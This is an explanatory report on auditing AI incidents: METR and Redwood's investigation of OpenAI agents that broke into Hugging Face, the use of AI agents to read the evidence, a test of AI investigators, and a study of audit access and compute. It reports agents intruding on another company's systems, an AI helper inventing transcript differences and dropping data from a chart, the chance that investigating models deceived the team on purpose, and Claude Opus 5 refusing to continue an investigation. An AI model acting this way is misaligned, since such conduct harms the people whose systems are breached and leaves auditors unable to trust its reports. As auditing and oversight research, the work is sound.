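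### METR's search problem at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026 shows how much a missing part of the data can matter. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the work. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their two main sources were a set of transcripts, which record each AI agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents had used. The team reduced the board's 1.2 million entries to more than 70,000 messages and files.

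| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | What the team could say about completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 280 | It was too uncertain to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The set contained a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Agents in the set produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internet addresses. To find out what this search had missed, the team drew 100 messages at random from the message board. Of the 15 that concerned the attack, only 3 were written by an agent the team found in the transcripts.

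Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate, since 3 out of 15 is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. A more detailed search by OpenAI found 6 of the 15. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the team had been trying to understand the attack from roughly 30 per cent of the evidence.

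OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any that mentioned the board. The team already had some of them. With this larger set, the team tried to trace another 100 random messages. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely author of 6 more, but could not trace the remaining one. The team's claim of "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than this sample alone can support, because 99 out of 100 is consistent with a true share just below 95 per cent. Many transcripts had gaps, so the team estimated that it had a bit over 90 per cent of the activity itself.

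The extra transcripts changed the findings as well as the statistics. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the team's overall understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit, and that until almost the end it had missed parts of the story it now considers essential. Reading the first 285 transcripts more carefully wouldn't have revealed those parts.

The message board was a good independent record, but agents had also communicated on other services, and the sample could not include those messages. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the messages sent through the system that hosted it. The estimate was consistent with what the team had seen, but the team didn't check it carefully.

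A full inquiry would have needed more data and a wider scope. On 3 August the team proposed a broader collection that would have made it more confident that it had seen everything relevant. OpenAI said this would take substantial additional time, and chose to go ahead with the existing data while the team described the data's limits. It later provided a narrower collection than the team had proposed. In July, METR had also published an outline of what such an investigation could cover, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The seven questions the team had agreed with OpenAI did not include the one about a wider pattern.

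### Using AI to read the evidence

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). If they averaged 3 million tokens, one person reading eight hours every day would need more than 65 years to get through all 1,300. An AI model could in principle process them in about ten minutes at the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute.

The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of twelve sweeps over the full set, the model looked for one kind of behaviour and rated the examples it found from 1 to 5. Other agents studied the highest-rated examples and some random ones, and wrote reports for the team. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team didn't have time to read much of the output from three of the sweeps.

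One of the team's agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep missed a kind of evidence that a later, more specific sweep found in at least 96 transcripts, and the later sweep also missed some cases. The team thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. The team also couldn't rule out that the model its agents ran on had misled them on purpose, since some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model.

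These errors add to the gaps in the data. If an auditor has 90 per cent of the relevant activity and its AI reader flags 70 per cent of what matters in it, the auditor has found 63 per cent of what matters overall. The auditor could estimate the share that the AI flags with another elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the passages it did not flag.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. An auditor who had to pay would have spent as much on this one incident as the AVERI framework expects an entire AAL-1 audit to cost. Free credits also mean that the developer supplies both the evidence and the means of reading it. OpenAI more than doubled the speed limit twice, but a less helpful developer could slow down an investigation by leaving the limit unchanged.

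### How well AI investigators do

*How good are slop-vestigators?* takes its title from "slop-vestigation", Greenblatt's half-joking name for the inquiry. It describes a test based on a different incident, in which human researchers investigated OpenAI agents that were posting on a German wiki. The test used 38 findings from the researchers' report. Twelve AI models received the wiki's logs and were told to work out what had happened.

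The score depended mostly on how many of the 38 findings a model reported, with 30 per cent for how well it summarised the overall story. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, at 51.5 per cent, although a weaker model took over partway through several of its runs because Opus 5 refused to continue. Scores usually rose with more time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29 per cent with ten minutes, 38.8 with half an hour and 48.6 with two hours. But GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did worse with two hours than with half an hour.

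Part of Astra's trouble was choosing what to report. When the researchers let the models write longer reports, Astra covered 6 percentage points more of the findings, the largest gain of any model they tested this way. An auditor who reads only an AI's short summary may therefore miss things the AI found.

OpenAI's models were also less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from an AI company. To check whether the models were protecting their maker, the researchers changed the names in the logs to Anthropic and Claude. OpenAI's models did about as badly then, and the researchers found no statistically significant bias towards any company. Whatever the cause, an auditor who used only one company's models could have missed the agents' origin, which was the most important fact about the incident.

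These scores probably overstate how well AI would do in a real audit. The models received a fixed set of logs that the test's creators knew contained the answers. The models didn't have to notice that evidence was missing or ask for more, which was the hardest and most valuable part of METR's investigation. On the other hand, they had at most two hours and worked alone, and a finding counted only if the human investigators had made it too.

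### How much data and computing power an audit needs

An auditor with a limited budget has to decide whether to ask for more access, more data or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how far an auditor can substitute one for another. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the size of each network, how many questions it could ask a model and how much of the model's internal workings it could see. They recorded how well the networks did with each combination.

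| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More data and computing power |
| Detect when a developer has swapped a model's real answer for another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internals, especially its early layers |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first layer of internal access; data and computing power helped modestly |

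When the lie detectors were tested on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data, extra access sometimes didn't help, but extra computing power still did. In negotiations, a developer that refuses to reveal a model's internals could offer more queries or computing power instead. For the second task, that trade would be bad for the auditor, who would give up the access that best reveals whether the developer is deceiving them by swapping answers.

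The experiments don't show how much data an auditor would need to search a company's records, because the data in them were questions put to a model and the largest simulated auditor had only 200,000 parameters. Goyal and colleagues say researchers could extend the method to documents and logs. To do this, they would need a collection in which they already knew every relevant item.

An auditor could make a rough version of that collection by adding relevant messages of its own to a copy of the developer's records. Suppose it adds 50 messages, written by former engineers in the style of the staff chat, and its AI search finds 40 of them. The search's recall for messages like these is then about 80 per cent. If doubling the computing budget raises the number found only from 40 to 41, the auditor would do better to spend its remaining time finding out which records it hasn't received.
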